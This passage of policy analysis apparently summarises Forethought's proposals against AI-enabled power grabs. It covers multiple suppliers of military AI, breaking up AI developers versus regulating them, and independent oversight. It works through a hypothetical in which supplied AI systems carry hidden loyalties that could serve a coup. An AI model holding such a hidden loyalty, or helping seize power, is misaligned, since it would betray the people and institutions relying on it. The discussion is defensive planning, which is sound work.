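Forethought recommends giving several independent institutions access to the strongest AI. If a president's lawyers could use a model to search for weaknesses in the Constitution, Congress and the courts would need a comparable model to find and fix them, and staff who understood it. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995, so a legislature can lose this kind of check through its own budget decisions.

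Armed forces could buy critical AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough machines to stage a coup. Suppose each supplier's systems have an independent 5 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 5 percent. With three, that chance falls to about 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least part of the force is compromised rises to 14 percent. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the other systems would resist, since a small compromised force might succeed if the rest did nothing.

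Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects the most durable safeguards to be those that no one can remove alone, such as government oversight and contract terms built into the technology.

### Breaking companies up or regulating them

Breaking up a dominant developer would create more people who could refuse an order, but it would probably take years. The Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. It sued Google over its search business in 2020, and in 2025 a judge declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. American law also doesn't prohibit a company from becoming dominant by making a better product, so a developer that pulled ahead through its own research might not have broken any law.

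An AI developer would be unusually easy to break up in one respect, because each new company could take a full copy of the model. The chips and researchers would be harder to share. Suppose one developer has half of the industry's computing power and two others have a quarter each. Splitting the largest in half would lower the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration from 3,750 to 2,500. But it could increase the pressure to rush, if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that dividing fixed resources shifts effort from safety to speed.

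Regulation could reduce that pressure without changing the number of companies if it limited how fast they all moved. It could also increase concentration. A rule that cost each developer $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. California avoids some of this problem by applying its heaviest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

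| Danger | After a break-up | Under regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | Probably greater without a common rule | Smaller if the rules limit speed |
| One company dominating | Smaller until a successor pulls ahead | Remains, and costly rules could entrench it |
| A power grab by executives | Harder, because rivals have similar AI | Harder if inspectors can see internal models |
| Abuse by a government | More companies could refuse, but officials could pressure them all | Possibly greater, because officials gain more control |
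| Theft or misuse of models | Greater, with more organisations to protect | Smaller if security rules work |
| Gradual loss of public influence | Mostly remains | Remains unless laws keep people in charge of important decisions |

A government could regulate the present developers and block mergers between them, which would preserve some competition without adding new developers to the race. It could also separate the officials who inspect AI from those who buy it. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That commission's independence has limits. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.
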